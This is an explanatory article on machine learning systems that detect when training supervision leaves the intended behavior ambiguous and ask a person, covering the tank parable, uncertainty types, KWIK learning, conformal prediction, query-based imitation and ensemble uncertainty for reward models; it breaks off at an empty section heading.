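# Learning systems that report when their training feedback is too thin to trust

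## When the examples do not settle what is wanted

A machine learning system that learns from people has limited supervision, meaning the labels, demonstrations, preference judgments or instructions that people supply to show what they want. Often more than one behavior fits this supervision. When those behaviors would differ on new cases, the intended behavior is underdetermined, and a system that picks one without reporting the ambiguity may act wrongly in those cases. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have looked for ways to make a system report the ambiguity so that a person can resolve it before the system acts.

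The usual illustration is a parable, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues tell in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognize that its training set had no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about such cases.

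The story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of it, traces it to a talk in the early 1960s at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network had only learned to tell bright from dim. Nobody seems to have followed up on his suggestion. Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 version is about woods with and without tanks, and doesn't include Soviet tanks.

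Student workers on one of machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich's projects photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, so the bubbles differed between classes. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that drove its output showed that it used the bubbles rather than the insects.

According to the essay, the parable exaggerates the danger, partly because engineers now brighten and darken training pictures at random, which makes brightness a poor cue. That is fair for brightness, but random brightening is itself a kind of supervision, because it shows the learner that light does not matter. Engineers can supply such supervision only for features they have thought of, and nobody had thought of bubbles.

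### Two rules with no training errors

Suppose the training set holds 50 pictures of Soviet tanks taken on a sunny day and 50 of American tanks taken on a cloudy day. A hypothesis is a rule, reward or policy that the learner thinks might be the intended one. Two simple hypotheses, "sort by tank type" and "sort by brightness", classify all 100 pictures correctly. Both would also make no errors on a held-out test set from the same two days, so ordinary testing would not distinguish them. But they give opposite answers for a picture of an American tank in bright sun.

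A standard classifier fits one set of weights rather than keeping track of both rules. Suppose a logistic model has two inputs, t and b, where t is +1 for a Soviet tank and −1 for an American one, and b is +1 for a bright picture and −1 for a dark one. The model computes a score s = w_t·t + w_b·b and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability of "Soviet". On every training picture t equals b, so the score is always plus or minus (w_t + w_b), and the training loss depends only on that sum. On the new picture t is −1 and b is +1, so the score is w_b − w_t, which the training set does not constrain.

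| Weight on type | Weight on brightness | Confidence in the right label, training pictures | Output for the American tank in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.8 | 99.9% | 99% Soviet |
| 5.8 | 1.2 | 99.9% | 99% American |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 99.9% | 50% each |

All three models have exactly the same training loss. Which one training reaches depends on factors such as the starting weights and how strongly each feature registers in the pixels, and none of these is evidence about what the user meant. The 99% in the first row therefore reflects the weights that training happened to reach, not what the user wanted. The same is true of the 50% in the last row, even though it looks like proper doubt.

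Large networks make this kind of error too. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88% confidence.

### Kinds of uncertainty, and two tests of a score

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or disagreement in the answers themselves. For example, no amount of studying a fair coin will reveal how it will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more supervision of the right kind would reduce it. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary. The uncertainty about the American tank in sunshine is epistemic, since one label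 would decide between the rules. A photograph so blurred that experts split evenly over it is closer to the aleatoric kind. For language models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the missing information can come from training data or from examples in the prompt.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of a system's uncertainty matters when the system can decline to answer, wait, or collect more data. If it must answer regardless, the source may not matter. They also concede that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurry, since two classes that overlap when described by one feature may separate completely once a second is measured. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) goes further, arguing that forcing every uncertainty into one of two categories creates conflicts. It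 calls for work that directly addresses underspecification, where the context lacks information the model needs.

A confidence score can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination, and it can have either without the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many cases, so the model is right on nine in ten of the pictures it labels with 90% confidence. Discrimination means that the cases the model gets wrong are ranked as more uncertain than those it gets right.

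Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and gives every label 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but a person who uses its confidence scores to choose 100 pictures to check would find only about 10 of the 100 errors, the same as by choosing at random. Now suppose it gives 99.9% confidence to the 900 labels it gets right and 99% to the 100 it gets wrong. It is now badly calibrated, since every label in the 99% group is wrong, but a person who checks the 100 pictures with the lowest confidence will find every error.

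Averages can also mislead. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case, which may differ from its reliability across all patients. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with agents, meaning language models that plan and use tools over many steps. In runs of up to 50 steps, pooling all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

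### Demonstrations and preferences

Labels are the simplest form of supervision. A learner can also be trained on demonstrations, in which a person does the task. The learner either copies the person's actions or infers the reward the person seems to be pursuing, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The tank problem applies to demonstrations too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that damages an office by using harsh materials that are useful on factory floors. Demonstrations from factories alone would fit both "use this cleaner on floors" and "use this cleaner on factory floors".

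With preference pairs, a person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. A reward model, trained on such choices to score outputs, then serves to train another model. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

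Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every reward does not change these percentages. This ambiguity is harmless, but others are not.

Suppose that in every training pair one answer is more accurate and longer than the other, by one unit each, and that people choose it 88% of the time. If the reward is w_a·accuracy + w_l·length, these choices show that the two weights sum to 2, but not how large each one is. Now compare a short, accurate answer with one that is a unit less accurate and a unit longer. A reward model with all its weight on accuracy gives the accurate answer an 88% chance of winning, one with all its weight on length gives it 12%, and one with equal weights gives it 50%. But 50% is also the correct output when people are evenly divided over a pair, so a single Bradley-Terry probability cannot show whether the weights are undetermined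 or people disagree.

Reports of this kind will also not reveal when the people judging consistently reward the wrong thing. Their judgments may be clear enough to determine the system's behavior, even though that behavior is bad. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* treats wrong rewards as a worse problem than biased data, because more data does not fix them.

### What to report, and when to ask

The simplest way for a system to report doubt is to give a special output, usually the symbol ⊥, which means "don't know", and leave the case to a person. This is called abstention, and the guarantees of KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning rely on it. An interval gives the person more information. "The probability of Soviet lies somewhere between 1% and 99%" is different from a firm 50%. One way to get such a range is to train an ensemble of models and measure how much their predictions differ.

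A system that predicts labels can give a set of possible answers, such as "Soviet or American", where one that predicts numbers would give an interval. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish a guarantee that the set will contain the true answer 95% of the time on average from a stronger guarantee that it will do so for each particular input. If American tanks in sunshine make up one picture in a hundred, a method can miss the true label on all of them and still meet the average guarantee.

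A question lets the learner choose what to find out. In active learning, the learner picks which cases a person labels. In the tank example, a good pick is the American tank in sunshine, because either answer eliminates one of the two rules. A language model can also ask the user directly whether they care about the tank or the light. Amodei and colleagues foresaw that it may be unclear what to ask when outputs are complex, and that there may be no time to ask in an emergency.

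Asking also takes at least some of a person's attention. Let c be the loss from asking and L the loss from an error, and assume that the person answers correctly and that a right action causes no loss. If the chance of error is p, the average loss is p × L from acting and c from asking, so the learner should ask when p is greater than c/L. For example, with c = 1 and L = 50, it should ask when the chance of error is above 2%. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may reject a case.

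Whether the learner asks when it should then depends on the accuracy of the reported p. If it reports 1% when the true chance of error is 20%, it acts without asking and loses 10 on average, when asking would have lost it only 1. Reporting 20% when the truth is 1% does less harm, because the learner loses 1 by asking when it would have lost 0.5 on average by acting. The first model in the table assigns 99% probability to a Soviet tank, so it reports a 1% chance of error and never asks.

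Chow's rule applies to each case separately, but when the uncertainty is epistemic rather than aleatoric, an answer can settle later cases as well. If one label would decide 20 such pictures, asking is worthwhile once the chance of error on each exceeds 0.1%.

Very large values of L also make calibration too hard to check by ordinary testing. If an error is a million times as bad as a question, the threshold is one in a million, and showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it takes about three million cases without an error. This is a large part of why methods that offer a proof are appealing.

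### Early statements of the problem

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, reached this problem by asking how a machine could learn human values. In their example, the training set labels happy humans "good" and needlessly suffering humans "bad". The simplest generalization may be that human-shaped things mimicking happiness are good, in which case the system might build animatronic dolls. They wanted a system that would find the "dimensions along which the training set gives no information" and ask its operators about them, a task they called ambiguity identification. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, applied the tank parable to values and added the worry that a system might ask irrelevant questions, such as spending a week on wind patterns before asking whether brains are necessary.

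Amodei and colleagues started from an engineering problem. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and is often highly confident in its mistakes. They wanted a model that often performs well on new data and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or seek human input. One standard remedy re-weights the training examples to resemble the new data, but they noted that this fails when the two are very different. In the tank case, there is no American tank in sunshine to re-weight. They also describe an agent that can request its reward on the episodes that would teach it most.

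Taylor and colleagues judged the underlying technical challenge to be the same and called it inductive ambiguity identification, but their standard was stricter. They had in mind guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they thought a 95% success rate insufficient where a single error could do great damage. Skill at the training task does not remove the difficulty. In the talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor pointed out that a classifier could be superhumanly good on pictures of house cats and dogs and still have no way to infer that wild cats count as cats.

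Researchers now take four main approaches to getting trustworthy reports of uncertainty from a learning system. In the strictest, the system answers only when every hypothesis that still fits the data gives the same answer. The second accepts estimates instead of guarantees, and judges uncertainty by how much many models disagree. The third measures what the training data covers and treats anything outside it as suspect. The fourth relies on training language models to say that they are unsure or to ask.

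## The case for answering only when every surviving hypothesis agrees

Some errors can't be remedied. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Most guarantees in learning theory concern averages over a long run, and a learner can meet them by trying everything and improving as it goes. If a car has a 0.1% chance of crashing on each trip, its average risk is low, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a crash. Calibration doesn't help, because a car that reports a 0.1% risk before every trip is perfectly calibrated and will still probably crash.

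Researchers who start from such cases want a learner to keep every hypothesis that fits the data, answer when all of them agree, and otherwise ask. If the intended hypothesis is among those kept, a unanimous answer is right. The learner doesn't need to know which hypothesis is intended, how probable each one is, or how typical the new case is. *Reliable prediction*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes the practical aim as predicting human answers where the predictions are reliable and gathering more training data where they are not.

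### KWIK learning

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) turned this idea into a formal standard in *Knows What It Knows*. They came to it from reinforcement learning, where an agent's own choices determine what data it sees. In their example, an agent travels repeatedly through a network by one of three paths and wants the one with the lowest total cost. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is a sum of them with unknown weights. On its first trip the agent takes the middle path, which costs 13, and learns that an edge with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit both observations. If the agent adopts those weights, it calculates that the other two paths cost 14 each, so it stays on the middle path and never finds out that the top path costs 12.

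A more careful learner works out which costs the data determines. An edge with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are, because [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0]. No combination of the observed edges gives [0, 0, 1], so that cost is unknown. The edge with the unknown cost is on the top path, and trying it once reveals everything the agent still needs.

The same reasoning gives a bound for any noiseless linear function of d variables. The learner outputs ⊥ ("don't know") only when the new input is not a linear combination of inputs whose outputs it has already seen. A d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent vectors, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most d times.

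A run of KWIK learning goes as follows:

1. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses H, a tolerance ε and a permitted chance of failure δ. The environment picks the true hypothesis from H. This is the assumption of realizability.
2. In each round the environment picks an input, which may be the worst possible one for the learner.
3. The learner gives an answer or outputs ⊥. An answer that is further than ε from the truth makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of a failed run must be at most δ.
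4. After a ⊥, the learner sees the correct output, possibly with noise. The total number of ⊥s must stay below a bound fixed in advance.

Older models of learning each omit one of these demands. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner must be accurate after a training period, but all inputs come from one fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound model, inputs can come in any order, but the learner may make a limited number of mistakes. *Ambiguity Detection*, a forum post on AI safety, wrongly objects that KWIK assumes independent draws from one distribution. The definition lets the environment choose every input adversarially. This matters because deployed systems often change their own inputs. For example, Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks after learning that the classifier is in use.

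### A run with three tank hypotheses

For a finite class without noise, Li and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a version space, the list of hypotheses that fit every label so far. If all of these hypotheses give the same output for a new input, the algorithm gives that output. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, receives the label, and deletes every hypothesis that got the label wrong.

The two earlier rules for the tank pictures, type and brightness, fit the original training pictures. So does a third rule (both), "Soviet if the tank is Soviet and the picture is bright."

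| New picture | Type | Brightness | Both | Output | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | All three |
| American tank, sunny | American | Soviet | American | ⊥, and a person answers "American" | Type, both |
| Another American tank, sunny | American | Deleted | American | American | Type, both |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | Deleted | American | ⊥, and a person answers "Soviet" | Type |

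In the third row the learner answers correctly even though it has not yet identified the right hypothesis. By the end of the fourth row it has asked twice and only one hypothesis remains, so it never asks again.

In general, a learner with H hypotheses needs at most H − 1 requests. It asks for a label only when surviving hypotheses disagree, so each label eliminates at least one of them. The true hypothesis always survives, which leaves only H − 1 to eliminate. The learner often needs fewer requests. If the Soviet tank under cloud had come first, its label would have eliminated both wrong hypotheses at once.

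Answering only when every surviving hypothesis agrees can require far fewer labels than memorizing every case. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. Ten patrons can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The owner therefore needs at most 89 labels to predict every fight.

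Noise increases the number of labels a learner needs, because a single label no longer eliminates a hypothesis. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within ε, with failure probability at most δ, the learner needs (1/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ) flips, or 738 flips to be within five percentage points with 95% confidence. For linear functions with noise, the bound rises from d to roughly d³/ε⁴.

### Committees and the disagreement coefficient

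Active learning also uses disagreement between hypotheses to decide which labels to request. In query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, the learner draws a few hypotheses at random from those that fit the data and requests a label when they disagree. This takes much less computation than checking every surviving hypothesis, but the committee can miss a disagreement among the survivors. If 5% of the surviving hypotheses call a new picture "American" and the rest call it "Soviet", a committee of two will disagree only 9.5% of the time, whereas a KWIK learner would always ask for the label.

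The number of labels an active learner needs depends on how quickly disagreement among the remaining hypotheses shrinks as they get closer to the true one. Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, from 2007, measures this. Consider the hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of inputs, and let D(r) be the fraction of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. The coefficient is the largest value of D(r)/r over all r.

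If the hypotheses are brightness thresholds and brightness is spread evenly, the thresholds within r of the true one disagree only in a band of width 2r around it, so the disagreement coefficient is 2. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 equally common landscapes, and the true rule labels every tank American. Each rival rule labels the tanks in one landscape Soviet and all others American. Each rival differs from the true rule on only 0.1% of pictures, but every picture is labeled differently by some rival. The coefficient is then 1,000, and a KWIK learner may have to request a label once for every landscape.

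The coefficient depends on how often each input occurs, so it has no direct use when an adversary picks the inputs. Even in active learning, the most popular algorithms whose performance depends on the coefficient are inefficient on some inputs, as Price and Zhou (2023) note in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*.

### Why a 95% guarantee was not enough

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, also has a proven guarantee, but a weaker one. In a common version, an engineer holds back 99 labeled pictures and gives each a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. The 95th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new picture, the method outputs every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

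The set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 95% of the time if the 100 pictures are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new picture's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This argument has an advantage over KWIK because it works for any classifier, however bad, and does not require realizability.

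Taylor and colleagues grant that a conformal predictor must usually give several labels for ambiguous cases, since it would otherwise miss its 95% target. But the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which they consider only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution. If all 99 tank pictures come from the same two days as the training set, a classifier that relies only on brightness will get very low scores on all of them. For an American tank in sunshine, the method will then output a set containing only "Soviet", with no sign that the picture breaks the exchangeability assumption.

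A 95% level also falls short of Taylor and colleagues' standard, since about 500 sets in 10,000 would miss the true label. An engineer can choose a higher level, but a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 held-back examples. With fewer, the method has to include every label in every set. A higher level also wouldn't help if exchangeability failed.

### Imitating a person who can take over

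For an agent that acts, one wrong action can also lead to situations that its training never covered. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied a learner that imitates a human demonstrator in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory had assumed that the learner could start over after each episode, which is impossible in, say, a sales representative's relationship with a client.

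The demonstrator may choose different actions in the same situation, so one observation doesn't rule out a hypothesis. The imitator instead keeps a probability for each model of the demonstrator and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. It considers only the leading models when it chooses an action. A model counts as leading if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability.

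For example, suppose one leading model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The minimums are 50%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 80%, so the imitator asks the remaining 20% of the time. If both models gave 50% to each of two actions, the minimums would add up to 100%, and the imitator would pick at random without asking. It therefore asks in response to epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

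The main assumption is again realizability: the true demonstrator must be one of the models, with some prior probability w. Cohen and colleagues prove that the demonstrator then stays among the leading models for the entire run with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1% and α is 0.01%, that is 99%. They also prove that the cubes of the imitator's query probabilities have an expected sum of at most

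|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, queries become rarer over time, although they may never stop. The proof first treats a learner that sees every action of the demonstrator. Any model that remains a leading one must converge on the truth, so the squared disagreements have a finite sum. The imitator learns only when it asks, and it asks with a probability equal to the disagreement, which turns the squares into cubes.

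A further theorem shows that an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The bound for a single step makes this plausible. Let p be the demonstrator's probability of taking some action and q the imitator's probability of asking. As long as the demonstrator is among the leading models, the lowest probability those models assign to the action is at most p, so the probability that it happens is at most p + q·p. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore never happens, and other risks grow by a factor of at most 1 + q per step, where q shrinks over time.

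The method did far better in a toy example than the theorems guarantee. The imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the demonstrator. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, of which about 12,000 called for a recommendation, it made about 487 queries on average, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the bound on the sum of cubes in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum cannot exceed 32,768. The proof shows that queries eventually become rare, but it gives no useful estimate of how many a real system would need.

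### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Keeping probabilities over many models often takes too much computation in complex environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies instead on similarity between situations. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

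The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues wanted the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. They assume what they call local generalization, which means that if the mentor's action is right for one input, using it for another input a distance s away lowers the payoff by at most L·s, for some constant L. For instance, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

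They first prove that this assumption is not enough. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action, so that the agent learns nothing about the other sections from a query in one. Let there be a million rounds and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and in those the agent can only guess between two actions. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and each wrong guess carries an average 1/40,000 chance of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%. In the worst case, the regret of any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds approaches 1.

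The positive theorem adds a limit on the mentor's complexity: the mentor's policy must come from a known class with finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. The inputs must also not be too concentrated in one region. (For fully adversarial inputs, a stricter measure called Littlestone dimension must be finite.) The regret then shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of input dimensions.

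The algorithm uses a standard method called Hedge, which weights each policy by how often it has matched the mentor. This limits how many times the agent chooses a different action from the mentor's. The agent also asks the mentor whenever the input is far from every earlier query in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. By local generalization, any remaining mistake then causes only a small loss. The number of mistakes times the loss from each provably goes to zero.

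This is looser than the KWIK rule, since the agent can act while plausible policies disagree, provided the situation is familiar. Plaut and colleagues loosened the rule because, if every departure from the mentor could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes. They prove that this is impossible without constant supervision, even with finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

An agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe, so the 2025 paper extended the result to agents that must also earn reward. Here, an action can permanently change which states the agent can reach. In the simplest such problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent on its own cannot tell which is which. Plaut and colleagues prove that with a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the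 share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The key step in the proof is that an agent whose actions nearly always lead where the mentor's would have led ends up in nearly the same states. Its total loss of reward is therefore at most about T times its regret in the catastrophe problem, and that regret is itself shrinking.

### The price, and the replies

Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple classes, such as small finite sets or linear functions with few dimensions. *Ambiguity Detection* raises the same objection for neural networks. If a class contains every possible labeling, the problem is worse than slow computation, because the surviving hypotheses will disagree on every new input. A strict KWIK learner over such a class would be safe but useless, since it could answer only for inputs whose labels it had memorized.

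Even modest hypothesis classes can require many labels. Consider rules of the form "Soviet only if features 1, 4 and 7 are all present", with n yes-or-no features to choose from. Li and colleagues note that a learner that may guess "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) labels. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million labels.

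Learning becomes harder still without realizability. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allowed even the best hypothesis in the class to have some error. They found that an efficient agnostic learner still makes reinforcement learning efficient, but that learning can be substantially slower even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues report that for linear functions in d dimensions, the number of labels needed may be exponential in d, compared with only d labels in the noiseless realizable case. This is probably because the learner can no longer trust steps such as 3 − 1 = 2, since combining slightly wrong outputs can magnify their errors.

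The results about acting have similar drawbacks. Cohen and colleagues show that their class of models could in theory include every program that runs in linear time, with longer programs getting exponentially smaller prior weights. A demonstrator described by a 1,000-bit program would have a prior weight w of around 2^(−1000). Since α must be smaller than w, the bound on queries grows with the fourth power of 1/w, here to at least 2^4000. In the 2025 result of Plaut and colleagues, the number of queries over T steps in n dimensions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 queries with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. They say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

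One reply is to give the learner more data before it starts. If half of the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single demonstration nearly doubles the weight of the true model. At that rate, about 1,000 demonstrations would make up for a starting weight of 2^(−1000). Cohen and colleagues concede that this fails when the models agree at first and differ only later, which is the situation in which behavior is underdetermined. Plaut and colleagues also expect an initial dataset to improve their bounds, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space by answering queries.

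Li and colleagues suggest building complicated learners out of simple ones. To cover two classes, a learner can run a KWIK algorithm for each and output ⊥ whenever either algorithm does or the two disagree. For example, suppose one class contains distances from an unknown point and the other contains straight lines. The observations 2 → 2 and 8 → 4 fit both |x − 4| and (x + 4)/3. At x = 1 these give 3 and 5/3, so the learner outputs ⊥ and can permanently drop one class once it sees the correct value. The total number of ⊥ outputs is at most the sum of the two algorithms' separate bounds plus one.

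Recent theory instead allows a few mistakes so that the learner can make far fewer requests. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), most inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert others. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, while abstaining on an ordinary one counts as an error. The learner estimates how much of the remaining ambiguity would survive under each possible label, and it abstains if at least 90% would survive either way. If one label would remove more than 10%, the learner can predict the other, since a wrong prediction would at least eliminate many hypotheses. Once the surviving hypotheses disagree on only a small share of ordinary inputs, the learner returns to the strict rule and abstains on every disagreement. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026)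 uses a similar test with a threshold of three quarters. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies the same kind of problem and, like KWIK, assumes that the true rule is in the class.

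## The case for estimating uncertainty from many models

Nobody can list all the hypotheses that still fit a neural network's training data, so the strict rule is of little use for neural networks. Even describing these hypotheses roughly, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the weights, takes too much memory. The distribution needs a number for every pair of weights, or around 10¹⁸ numbers for a network with a billion weights. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, name this growth in memory with network size as a main obstacle to exact methods.

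Researchers who take the practical view reply that a learner doesn't need to consider every hypothesis that fits the data. A handful of networks that all fit it will tend to agree on cases like the training cases and differ elsewhere, so their disagreement shows where data is short. A unanimous answer is no longer guaranteed to be right, but the method works with large networks and doesn't abstain just because one far-fetched hypothesis gives a different answer. It can also rank cases by how much the networks disagree, which is enough when a person has time to check only a few.

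A small test by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, supports the idea. They trained ten networks on eight points from a wavy curve and compared the spread of the networks' predictions with that of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that computes its uncertainty directly but requires too much computation on large datasets. The two spreads looked much alike. However, Menda and colleagues had rescaled them to the same total, so the test compared only where each spread was wide or narrow, not its overall size.

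### Four ways to get many models

The three models in the earlier tank table form a small ensemble. If K models give an input the scores s₁ to s_K, the ensemble's prediction is their mean and its uncertainty u is their standard deviation:

s̄ = (1/K) Σ s_k  and  u = √( Σ (s_k − s̄)² / (K − 1) ).

For the American tank in sunshine, the scores are 4.6, −4.6 and 0, so the mean is 0 and u is 4.6. For a Soviet tank from the training set, all three scores are 7, so u is 0.

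These models differ only because they start with different weights. Type and brightness always match in the training pictures, so each training step changes their two weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays at its starting value. Training therefore removes the random differences between models only where the data constrains the answer. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), different random starts were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, also penalizes each model for moving far from its random start.

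This also means the size of the spread is partly arbitrary. If every starting weight is within 0.01 of zero, all members will put the American tank between 49.5% and 50.5%, and they will appear to agree that the odds are about even. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers usually choose such settings without thinking about the ensemble's diversity.

Training several complete language models takes a lot of compute, so many teams train several small adapters on one model instead. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a correction, replacing W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Ten such adapters together have less than 4% as many numbers as W. Each adapter produces its own reward, and the formulas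 for the mean and spread stay the same.

Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network in place of many models. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions. The network processes the same input K times with different units off, and the K outputs replace those of K separate models. This takes less compute than training K models, but part of the spread in the outputs is unrelated to missing data. In the tank model with equal weights, switching off one input lowers the score of a training picture from 7 to 3.5, regardless of how many training pictures there were. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work that found dropout a poor approximation to the distribution it is meant to represent.

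A Bayesian linear head needs no sampling. The language model turns each answer into a vector z, and the reward is θᵀz, where θ is a list of weights with a Gaussian prior. Let d be the vector of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Then

H = λI + Σ d dᵀ  and  u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where the sum covers all training pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero.

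In the earlier example, the preferred answer is always one unit more accurate and one unit longer, so every d is (1, 1). With 100 such pairs and λ = 1, H has 101 on its diagonal and 100 off it. For a new pair with the same difference, u is √(2/201), or about 0.10. If the new pair instead compares a short, accurate answer with a longer, less accurate one, the difference is (1, −1) and u is √2, or about 1.41, the same as before any training. It would stay at that value however many pairs of the old kind were added, but one comparison of the new kind would lower it to 0.82.

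This is a graded version of the KWIK rule for linear functions, which abstains when a new input is not a combination of earlier ones. The full formula also weights each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice, because a nearly certain choice provides little information. *RewardUQ* omits the weights so that updating H with new comparisons takes little computation. But the head can only detect gaps in the features that z encodes. If the language model's vectors didn't encode length, H could not reveal a shortage of data about length. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, heads on a frozen model did much better when that model had been tuned on preferences, and no estimator was best in every setting.

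### Centering the rewards

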